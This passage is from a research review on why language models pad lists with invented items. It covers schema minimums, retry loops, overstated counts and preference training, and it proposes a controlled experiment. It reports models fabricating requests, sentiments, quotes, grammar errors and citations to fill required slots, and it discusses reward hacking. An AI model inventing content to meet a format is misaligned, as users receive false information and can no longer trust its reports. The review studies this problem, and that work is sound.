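| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.3% | 44.8% | 18.0% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.1% | 60.9% | 42.2% | 43.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.4% | 62.5% | 16.0% | 29.9% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 42.2% | 57.8% | 18.7% | 49.5% |
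| Ministral 3 14B | 50.2% | 67.7% | 32.7% | 24.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33.9% | 64.2% | 39.3% | 40.6% |
| All eight | 34.5% | 55.4% | 31.0% | 51.0% |

On average, the "fewer is fine" sentence removed the whole effect of the minimum, but models given it missed 24.3% of the true items, compared with 17.0% when no count was stated. Olmo's share of missed items tripled to 34.6%, while Gemma's hardly changed. The sentence solved the problem almost completely for Gemma but solved only half of it for Qwen3.5-27B. Four of the hosted models, including Kimi K3, still did not return to the list length they gave with no count. Results varied so much between models that a developer would have to test the sentence on the model in question.

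The N/A option cut over-counting from 90.1% to 51.0%, and models missed fewer true items than when the prompt gave no count. It barely helped the two smallest models. With this option, Ministral over-counted least of all but missed 29.4% of the true items, apparently because it used "N/A" too often.

"Up to *k*" in prose gave the best balance between wrong and missing items, with an F1 of 0.60 compared with 0.53 for no count. A developer who wants fewer wrong entries in total might prefer it, even though more lists contained padding.

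An instruction in the prompt can work much better when the format doesn't demand anything. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested two models on questions that the reference material covered only in part. Without guidance, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. One sentence telling them to stay within the material cut these rates to 0% and 6%. Llama then withheld an answer on 7% of the parts that the material did cover, but Claude didn't have this problem. Both models could evidently hold back when clearly told to, but usually didn't by default.

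### Sending a short list back

Many programs check a model's output against the schema and ask again if it fails. In a typical version, described by Verma (2026) in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, the program adds the error message to the prompt and retries up to three more times. This makes sense for a missing bracket or a misspelled field name. But when a list is too short because the document contains too few items, the program is prompting the model to add items that don't exist.

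Barali and Paudel sent each short list back once with the error. The table covers documents that had fewer items than the minimum.

| Model | Over-counted before | Over-counted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.2% | 44.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 14.0% | 78.3% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 21.5% | 81.6% |

The rates before the retry are low partly because only lists below the minimum were sent back. This selection also makes the retry harmful in practice, because it leaves the padded lists alone and puts pressure on the short ones, most of which had no surplus. Verma's version allows two more attempts than this test, so it might produce even more padding.

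An error message that also allowed a shorter list might avoid the problem, but Barali and Paudel didn't test one. A program could also accept a short list after the first failure and flag it for a person to check.

### Longer reasoning

With reasoning turned on, Qwen3.5-9B's over-count rate under a shown minimum rose from 43–47% to 81–83%, depending on the run, even though reasoning gives a model a chance to notice that the items have run out. Gemma's rate rose slightly, from 61.8% to 66.1%, though its lists did not get longer on average. Kimi K3's rate rose too, but its two runs also differed in how randomly the model chose its words, so reasoning may not explain the increase.

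In 88% to 89% of Qwen's padded answers, the reasoning contained a phrase acknowledging the shortfall. Barali and Paudel found these phrases with an automatic search and didn't read the reasoning themselves, so some matches may be wrong. If most are right, Qwen's padding wasn't usually a counting mistake.

### PhantomFill and inputs with no answer

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested what happens when an input contains nothing to extract. One set of inputs was social media posts that showed thousands of likes and hundreds of replies, but not the text of any reply. Thirteen models had to describe how people were reacting. They answered in prose, in a schema that allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value, or in a schema that required a sentiment, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote.

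| Model | Invented an answer in prose | With an escape option | With required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |

The result was clearest for GPT-5.5. When it answered in prose, it almost always pointed out that it couldn't see any replies, and when it was given an escape option, it always used that option. When the fields were required, it reported a mood every time. The post and the question stayed the same, so the format made the difference.

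When the fields are required, a model can't answer honestly within the schema, so the last column measures whether it will break the format. Claude Haiku broke it in all 40 trials, honestly explaining in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. Many programs would treat such a reply as a crash.

Usman counts any stated sentiment as an invention, which seems a little strict. In a second set of inputs, about untranscribed customer calls, GPT-5.5 described the customer as "frustrated" after reading that the case was high priority and that the customer had contacted the company three times before. A person might guess the same, though a claim about what customers said would be harder to defend.

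GPT-5.5 mostly avoided making such claims about the calls. It made up a sentiment in all 20 trials but never a quote, instead writing in the quote field that none was available. It put invented complaints into the list with a minimum length in only three trials. This result suggests that a disclaimer can fit in such a list, although Usman groups these lists with fixed-choice fields as places where it can't. The model can write "no complaint recorded" as a text entry in a list, but it can't choose that from a menu of sentiments unless the developer adds it.

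The open models failed to use the escape option far more often than Barali and Paudel's larger models failed to use "N/A". Even when the decoder enforced the schema and the schema permitted "insufficient evidence", five open models never used an escape option for the sentiment, themes or quote in about 200 trials. These were mostly smaller and older models. Barali and Paudel also gave written instructions on when to use "N/A", which may have helped more than listing it in the schema.

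Instructions aren't reliable either. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment without evidence. When the fields were required, this instruction stopped Microsoft's phi-4 from inventing answers but made no difference to four others, including GPT-5.5. Usman ran only ten trials per model, but the results contrast with those in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*. A one-sentence instruction can stop a model from filling gaps in prose but have no effect when a form requires an answer.

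### When the prompt states a wrong number

A number in an ordinary sentence can also control the length of a list. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) gave six models 123 short passages by learners of English, each with three to seven grammatical errors. Some prompts overstated the number of errors by two, and others understated it by two.

The two stated numbers differed by four, and the number of errors reported by GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed by 3.3 to 3.7, or 82% to 94% of that gap. The counts from two Gemini models differed by no more than 0.2, but these models reported too few errors whatever the prompt, so they may not be any better at resisting a false number.

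Stating a number could also shorten a list. Without one, GPT-5.4 reported about seven errors too many, and even a prompt that overstated the count reduced the excess to two. When the prompt stated the true number, the models' totals became far more accurate, but their corrections improved only a little.

In Yang's clearest example of padding, the passage had four errors. When the prompt gave no number, GPT-4o found one of them, the word "theirselves". When told there were six, it listed that one and five others that weren't among the four, including four complaints about spaces before punctuation. Yang describes these spaces as nonexistent. I'm less sure, because the annotated version of this dataset puts spaces before punctuation, and Claude Haiku reported similar spacing errors in another passage when the prompt gave no number. If the spaces were in the text GPT-4o received, most of the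 added items described something that was there, but GPT-4o still used them to reach six while missing three of the real errors.

Yang's prompts state that the errors exist, whereas a minimum in a schema makes no claim about the document. A proofreader whose client insists that a page has six mistakes would reasonably look harder and include doubtful ones. This difference may partly explain why Barali and Paudel's models followed a change in the number less closely. Yang doesn't try to determine whether the models were anchoring on the number, copying it or following an instruction.

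Older models behaved similarly when recalling facts from memory. In *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024), models had to continue lists such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", although there are only five. The models tended to give correct items first, then invented ones, then repeats. More capable models replaced repeats with inventions, which are harder to notice. Nearly all the chat-tuned models invented more when prompted to list only facts they were sure of and stop when they ran out. The "fewer is fine" sentence worked much better in 2026, perhaps because the models had improved, but also because they could read a document instead of relying on memory.

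### Why frontier closed models may differ

Barali and Paudel tested no closed models but suggest that these may pad less. They cite GPT-5.5, which invented items three times in 20 trials when the list had a minimum length, but that figure comes only from the customer calls. Usman reports that, on the social media posts, GPT-5.5 listed three themes from replies it had never seen. It isn't clear how often it did this, but the model evidently handled similar lists very differently in the two settings.

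There are better reasons to expect a difference. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 nearly always used an escape option when they had one, and most open models didn't. The Claude models also sometimes refused to fill in a form. When asked about the untranscribed calls, Opus returned valid JSON in its own format, with a status of "insufficient data" and a reason. A program could detect that reply and handle it without crashing or accepting an invented complaint.

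Yang's results suggest the opposite, since GPT and Claude models followed a stated number closely. Size doesn't seem to help either, since the largest hosted models padded their answers so much. The behavior probably depends on whether a company has trained its model for cases where the format and the facts conflict. The three Claude models in Usman's study behaved so differently that even a single company's models can't be expected to act alike. All these models now have successors.

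Training can't make a model return fewer items than the software around it enforces. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide says that responses will always match the developer's schema, except when the model refuses for safety reasons or runs out of space. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guide also guarantees a match, by restricting which tokens the model can produce. If such a system enforces a minimum of three items and fewer exist, even a perfectly honest model has to write three entries and fill the extra ones with either padding or placeholders.

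AWS's Bedrock service supports such a minimum only if it is zero or one. A developer who wants at least three entries there has to put the number in the prompt and check the result, and may then add the kind of retry that made padding so common.

Most of Barali and Paudel's conditions don't need enforcement, so anyone with access to a closed model could run them. Running seven models on Bedrock cost them about $59. Closed models would cost more, but the experiment would still be cheap and much more informative than extrapolating from GPT-5.5's 20 trials.

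### Whether this is only obedience

Barali and Paudel accept that the models padded their lists partly because they were following instructions. The schema set a minimum of three items, and Qwen returned three. The results support this explanation, since most models stopped padding when the prompt allowed a shorter list.

But padding breaks part of the schema for emails, which describes the list as "Things the sender asks the recipient to do or to provide". "Thanks, Alan" isn't a request. Qwen couldn't list three real requests, so it had to break either the rule about the number of entries or the rule about their content, and it broke the one about content. That rule is harder to check, because a program can easily count entries but deciding whether each one is a request takes judgement.

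A model could have followed the instruction without padding its list by returning the one request and two entries of "N/A", or a short list with a note. When shown a minimum, the eight models did something like this in only 5.6% of their answers, although Gemma did so in 18.5%.

Models also padded their lists when the prompt set no minimum, so obeying a minimum can't explain all of the padding. With no count stated, they listed more items than existed for 34.5% of documents, and listed at least one item for 34.9% of the documents that contained none. Asking for "up to five" items made over-counting more common too, even though it doesn't require five, but those prompts also changed the wording of the instruction.

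Obedience is therefore a good explanation for most of the items added when a prompt sets a minimum, but it doesn't explain well the extra items that models add without one. This matters for tracing padding to rater preferences, because a model that adds entries to satisfy a schema may have learned only to follow instructions. The cause matters less to the person with two extra tasks on a to-do list. A new employee given the same form and email would probably write down the one request and leave the other two lines blank.

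## Whether preference training causes fabricated padding

Models often add surplus items even when nobody asks for a specific number, so obedience can't explain those items. Models may have learned to add them from training on human ratings. The argument for this has five steps, some much better supported than others.

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Raters reward lists that look fuller | Indirect |
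| Models learn a usual number of items from those rewards | Missing, apart from analogies |
| Some questions have fewer true items than that | Direct |
| Stopping short or admitting a gap costs the model | Direct for automatic grading, indirect for raters |
| Models therefore fill the remaining places | Direct for the padding, missing for the "therefore" |

Some questions have few or no true items to list. For example, a user might ask for the requests in an email that contains only one or none. It's less clear how often ordinary users ask such questions.

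### From fuller lists to a usual count

People choose lists over prose when the content is the same, but nobody seems to have tested whether they prefer six items to four. Reward models do give higher scores to answers that name many topics than to answers that explain one.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, provide slightly more direct evidence about human voters. For about 5,200 Chatbot Arena votes, they had GPT-4 Turbo rate both answers on 29 properties, then used a regression to estimate how much each property mattered. When users asked for advice, the three properties they rewarded most were rich information, length and good formatting. A long list has all three, but the number of items wasn't one of the properties, and an answer with rich information may simply be better.

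Answer length is the nearest analogy for how rewards could lead to a usual item count. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) used two preference datasets with only a small bias towards longer answers. After ordinary DPO, the model's answers were twice as long on average, far outside the range in the data. A slight preference for six items over five could grow in the same way. Even without a fixed habit of listing five or ten items, a general push towards more items would carry a model past the true count.

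There is some evidence that preference training pushes models to give more citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested three families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Every copy answered the same 900 questions under four prompts. The table gives the average number of citations per answer.

| Model family | Base | After example answers | After DPO | Final |
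|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.26 | 0.89 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.91 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.09 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 1.31 |

DPO raised the number of citations by between 53% and 75%, and the last training stage hardly changed it. This may be the best available evidence that preference training makes models supply more items of some kind. But the answers may also have become longer, and the preference pairs surely differed in many ways besides citations.

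### Whether an honest short answer loses

In all nine groups of questions that Li and colleagues highlight, admitting limits was among the three properties human voters liked least. Voters also cared surprisingly little about errors. The table shows, for each kind of error, how often the answer with fewer errors would win if the two answers were otherwise equal.

| Who chose | Fewer minor errors | Fewer moderate errors | Fewer severe errors |
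|---|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 49.0% | 52.5% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.1% | 58.0% | 76.2% |

One invented item in a list of five might well count as a minor or moderate error. If so, these voters would be barely more likely to prefer an answer that left it out.

The contrast with GPT-4 Turbo probably makes the model look like a better judge than it is, because the model also annotated the errors. As a judge, it would probably miss any mistake it had missed as an annotator, while a human voter might have noticed that mistake.

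A bigger problem is that voters' dislike of "admitting limits" may not extend to answers such as "There are only three." The votes date from 2023, when chatbots often refused requests or apologised for being a language model, and voters disliked admissions most in reply to unsafe requests and in casual conversation. "There are only three" is a complete answer, and raters might like it. Nobody appears to have tested whether they do.

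Judge models don't consistently rate cautious answers lower either. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a dataset of answers about images rated by GPT-4V. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges, such as "appears to be". Fein and colleagues found the opposite when they put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of an answer. Perhaps judges favor soft wording as long as the answer still makes a claim. If so, they could rate a list with a hedged fourth item above the same list without it.

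Automatic grading makes the penalty for answering "I don't know" explicit. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that if a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit. They propose telling models to answer only when their confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, so that guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above *t*.

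Their argument is about whether to answer at all, and it doesn't carry over neatly to lists. If a grader accepts only the exact set of true items, one surplus item ruins a complete list, so padding is a bad bet. If the grader measures only recall, padding is free. F1 falls in between. Suppose a list has *c* correct items out of *m*, the true count is *n*, and one more item has probability *q* of being a true one that the list lacks. Adding it raises the expected F1 when

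$$\frac{2(c+q)}{m+n+1} > \frac{2c}{m+n}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{c}{m+n} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

GPT-5.4 averages an F1 of 36.5% on ListQA. For a list with that score, adding an item raises the expected F1 if the item has more than about an 18% chance of being right. This threshold falls as F1 falls, so training on F1 would push a model to guess more on questions it knows less about. Once a list is complete, any further item would be wrong and would lower F1.

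### What training does to abstention

Rewards for declining to answer affect how often models decline. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained models with different penalties for declining answerable questions. Without a penalty, the model declined far too often and its accuracy on those questions dropped sharply. Adding a penalty restored the accuracy. Ordinary training on mathematics problems biases models toward answering, according to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), because declining never earns a reward.

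These rewards, however, come from programs, not raters. If raters were teaching models to hide gaps, abstention should fall when preference training begins. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured abstention after each stage of training the Tülu 3 models, using 20 datasets that include many questions with no good answer. On most kinds of question, the models became better at abstaining after training on example answers, and better again after DPO, the preference-training stage. They became worse in the final stage, which rewarded them for correct mathematics and for following checkable instructions. Models tuned for reasoning also abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from.

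The exception is questions that lack a detail the answer depends on, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the prompt states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Tülu became worse at abstaining on these, with a sharp drop during training on example answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples contained too few such questions. If so, the drop reflects a gap in the training data rather than rater preferences.

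This evidence goes against the argument, at least for Tülu, but it isn't conclusive, because a model can get better at recognising unanswerable questions and still become more confident in its ordinary mistakes. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a finding that confident errors grew across the same Tülu stages. Tuning can also make models abstain too often. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that merely offering an extra option could make models decline questions they could answer, and that this tendency emerged through instruction tuning.

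How often models abstain seems to depend little on the penalty for a wrong answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 leading models of the time how many points a wrong answer would lose them, and they almost never abstained, whether the penalty was 1 point or 100. A year later, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested open models with the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, and raising the threshold barely changed how often they abstained. This looks like a habit from training, but the results don't show which part of training produced it.

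### Padding before and after tuning

Models padded lists even without preference training. The clearest evidence, now dated, comes from 2024, when Ivgi and colleagues asked several models for 25 facts. The Pythia models, a small family with no preference training, also gave true facts first, then inventions, then repeats. The larger Pythia models still padded when the prompt named no number. They repeated fewer items than the smaller ones (9.7 per list against 16.4) but invented more (6.2 against 2.9). The models never abstained when asked about people who don't exist. Invented items made up about 15% of the answers from models with under a billion parameters and over 30% from larger ones.

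On average, the tuned versions of these and other models repeated themselves less and invented more. The change was larger in the Llama and OLMo models, which had more tuning than the Pythia ones. Llama 3 70B was an exception, as its tuned version gave fewer facts of every kind because it often stopped early or changed the subject. Ivgi and colleagues compared base models with tuned ones, so their results can't separate the effect of training on ratings from that of training on example answers. Later studies of padding have mostly used only tuned models, and none seems to have repeated the comparison with requests known to ask for more items than exist.

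Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran made the closest recent comparison, between base and tuned models on ListQA. The table gives the results for all three pairs, where "too short" means fewer than three items.

| Model | Too short, base | Too short, tuned | F1, base | F1, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.6% | 29.0% | 9.1% | 16.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 6.3% | 11.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 10.2% | 20.2% | 8.6% | 13.4% |

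The tuned models also gave better answers. They stopped short more often than the base models, which counts against the idea that tuning taught them to fill lists, although the worked examples in the base models' prompts may explain some of the difference. The way the benchmark sorts errors may also explain some of it, because the base versions of Gemma and the larger Qwen model more often gave no list at all than their tuned versions did. If those answers also count as short, the rate for the larger Qwen model rises only from 16.0% to 20.8% with tuning, but the rate for Gemma still rises from 17.5% to 31.0%.

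Tuning clearly increased citation fabrication, but mostly before the preference stage. Naboulsi found that the share of answers with an invented or misused citation rose steeply after training on example answers, then levelled off. Answers contained more citations after DPO, but the extra citations apparently did little to raise that share.

Naboulsi also tested each model with different prompts. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 34% to 74% in tuned models and fell from 9% to 1% in base models. Base models' rates were low partly because they didn't follow the instruction, so the results don't show that base models are more careful. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect than asking for citations, so length alone doesn't explain the rise in tuned models. But the citation prompt set an explicit minimum, and Naboulsi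 accepts that instruction-following alone could produce the same results.

Naboulsi then trained a simple preference model using only surface features of the citations, with no information about whether they were real. It scored the tuned models' answers higher 86% of the time, because they had more citations. A rater who never checks sources could also favor answers with more citations, but this result doesn't show that the raters behind the tuned models did.

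The best causal evidence on preference data and fabrication comes from *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), which does not concern lists. In that study, standard DPO raised the hallucination rate of Qwen2-7B from 18.2% to 23.8% and that of Gemma-2-9B from 7.2% to 9.2%. A version of DPO that took factual accuracy into account lowered the rate in every model, in one case from 42.4% to 8.4%. Preference training can evidently increase or reduce fabrication, depending on what it rewards. Kalai and colleagues likewise note that it has reduced some errors, such as repeating conspiracy theories.

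### Rival explanations

Models may pad because their training rewarded them for meeting requested counts. IFEval, a popular test of instruction-following, includes requests such as using a keyword at least three times, and a program checks the result. Training on this kind of check rewards a model for reaching the number even if the content is false. This would explain why a stated minimum makes models pad, as Barali and Paudel found. It might also explain why Tülu became worse at abstaining in its last training stage, though the mathematics training could equally be the cause. It doesn't explain padding when the prompt gives no number.

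Web text explains padding better than preference training does. A page titled "25 films set in Venice" has 25 entries, and a model that has read many such pages will tend to keep a list going, especially when the prompt ends with "1.", as Ivgi and colleagues' prompts did. If this explanation is right, base models should pad too, and they do. It accounts less well for the rise in invented items after tuning, unless tuned models invent more only because they have stopped repeating themselves.

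Ignorance is another possible explanation. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model that fits its training data well must make some errors, even if the data contain none. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, if 20% of them appear only once in the data, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Ignorance explains a wrong third item in a list of three very well, and giving models the source page removed most of the errors in ListQA. But it doesn't explain why a model given the whole email lists "Thanks, Alan" as a request.

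These causes can work together. When a model doesn't know a fourth item, its training affects whether it stops at three or makes one up. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of ratings by studying finished models.

### The missing experiment

The experiment would start from one base model and train it on example answers with evenly varied item counts, so that it had no strong default. Researchers would then make several copies and give each the same preference pairs with different labels:

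- the list with more items always wins
- the list with fewer items always wins
- the list with five items beats any other
- the winner is random

Every question in the training pairs should have at least ten true answers, such as countries in Africa, and both lists should contain only true items. Training would then never reward a copy for a false item, so a copy that later invented items would have to be generalising from the number of items in the preferred lists.

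The two lists in a pair should also be about equally long. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), the preference pairs favoured more accurate answers, which tend to be shorter, so DPO could train the model to write much shorter answers unless the paired answers matched in length. But when two lists are equally long, the one with more items has less detail on each. A second run with equal detail per item would help to separate the effect of item count from the effect of detail.

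Each test question would have between zero and eight correct items. Half the questions would come with a document, and the model would answer the other half from memory. Most prompts would not state a number of items, but some should, to test whether the model follows it. People would sort the surplus items into inventions, irrelevant text and split items, because automatic labels are least reliable for inventions. Each version would need several training runs, since even runs with the same labels can differ.

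| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The "more wins" copy invents more items than the random copy | A preference for item count can cause fabrication |
| It adds more real but irrelevant text, but no more inventions | The preference causes padding but not fabrication |
| Its lists are longer only when more true items exist | The model learned to be thorough, and the argument fails at its last step |
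| The "five wins" copy gives about five items whatever the true count | Preferences can teach a usual count |
| The copies differ only when the prompt states a number | The preference strengthens obedience to counts, not a default |
| All copies pad equally, even with a document | The cause lies earlier in training |
| All copies add false items equally, but only from memory | Ignorance is the main cause |

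*Learning to Reason for Factuality* used only 3,700 pairs for its DPO training, so a version with a small model should be affordable.

A positive result would still come from artificial labels, like those in Zhang and colleagues' experiments on list formatting. It would show that a preference for more items can make a model fabricate items, but real raters may have only a weak preference for more items, or none. The follow-up would train one copy of the model on real raters' labels and another on the same labels, but with ties wherever two answers differ mainly in item count. If the first copy invented more items than the second, ordinary ratings would be a cause of fabricated padding, and the size of the difference would show how much of it they cause.
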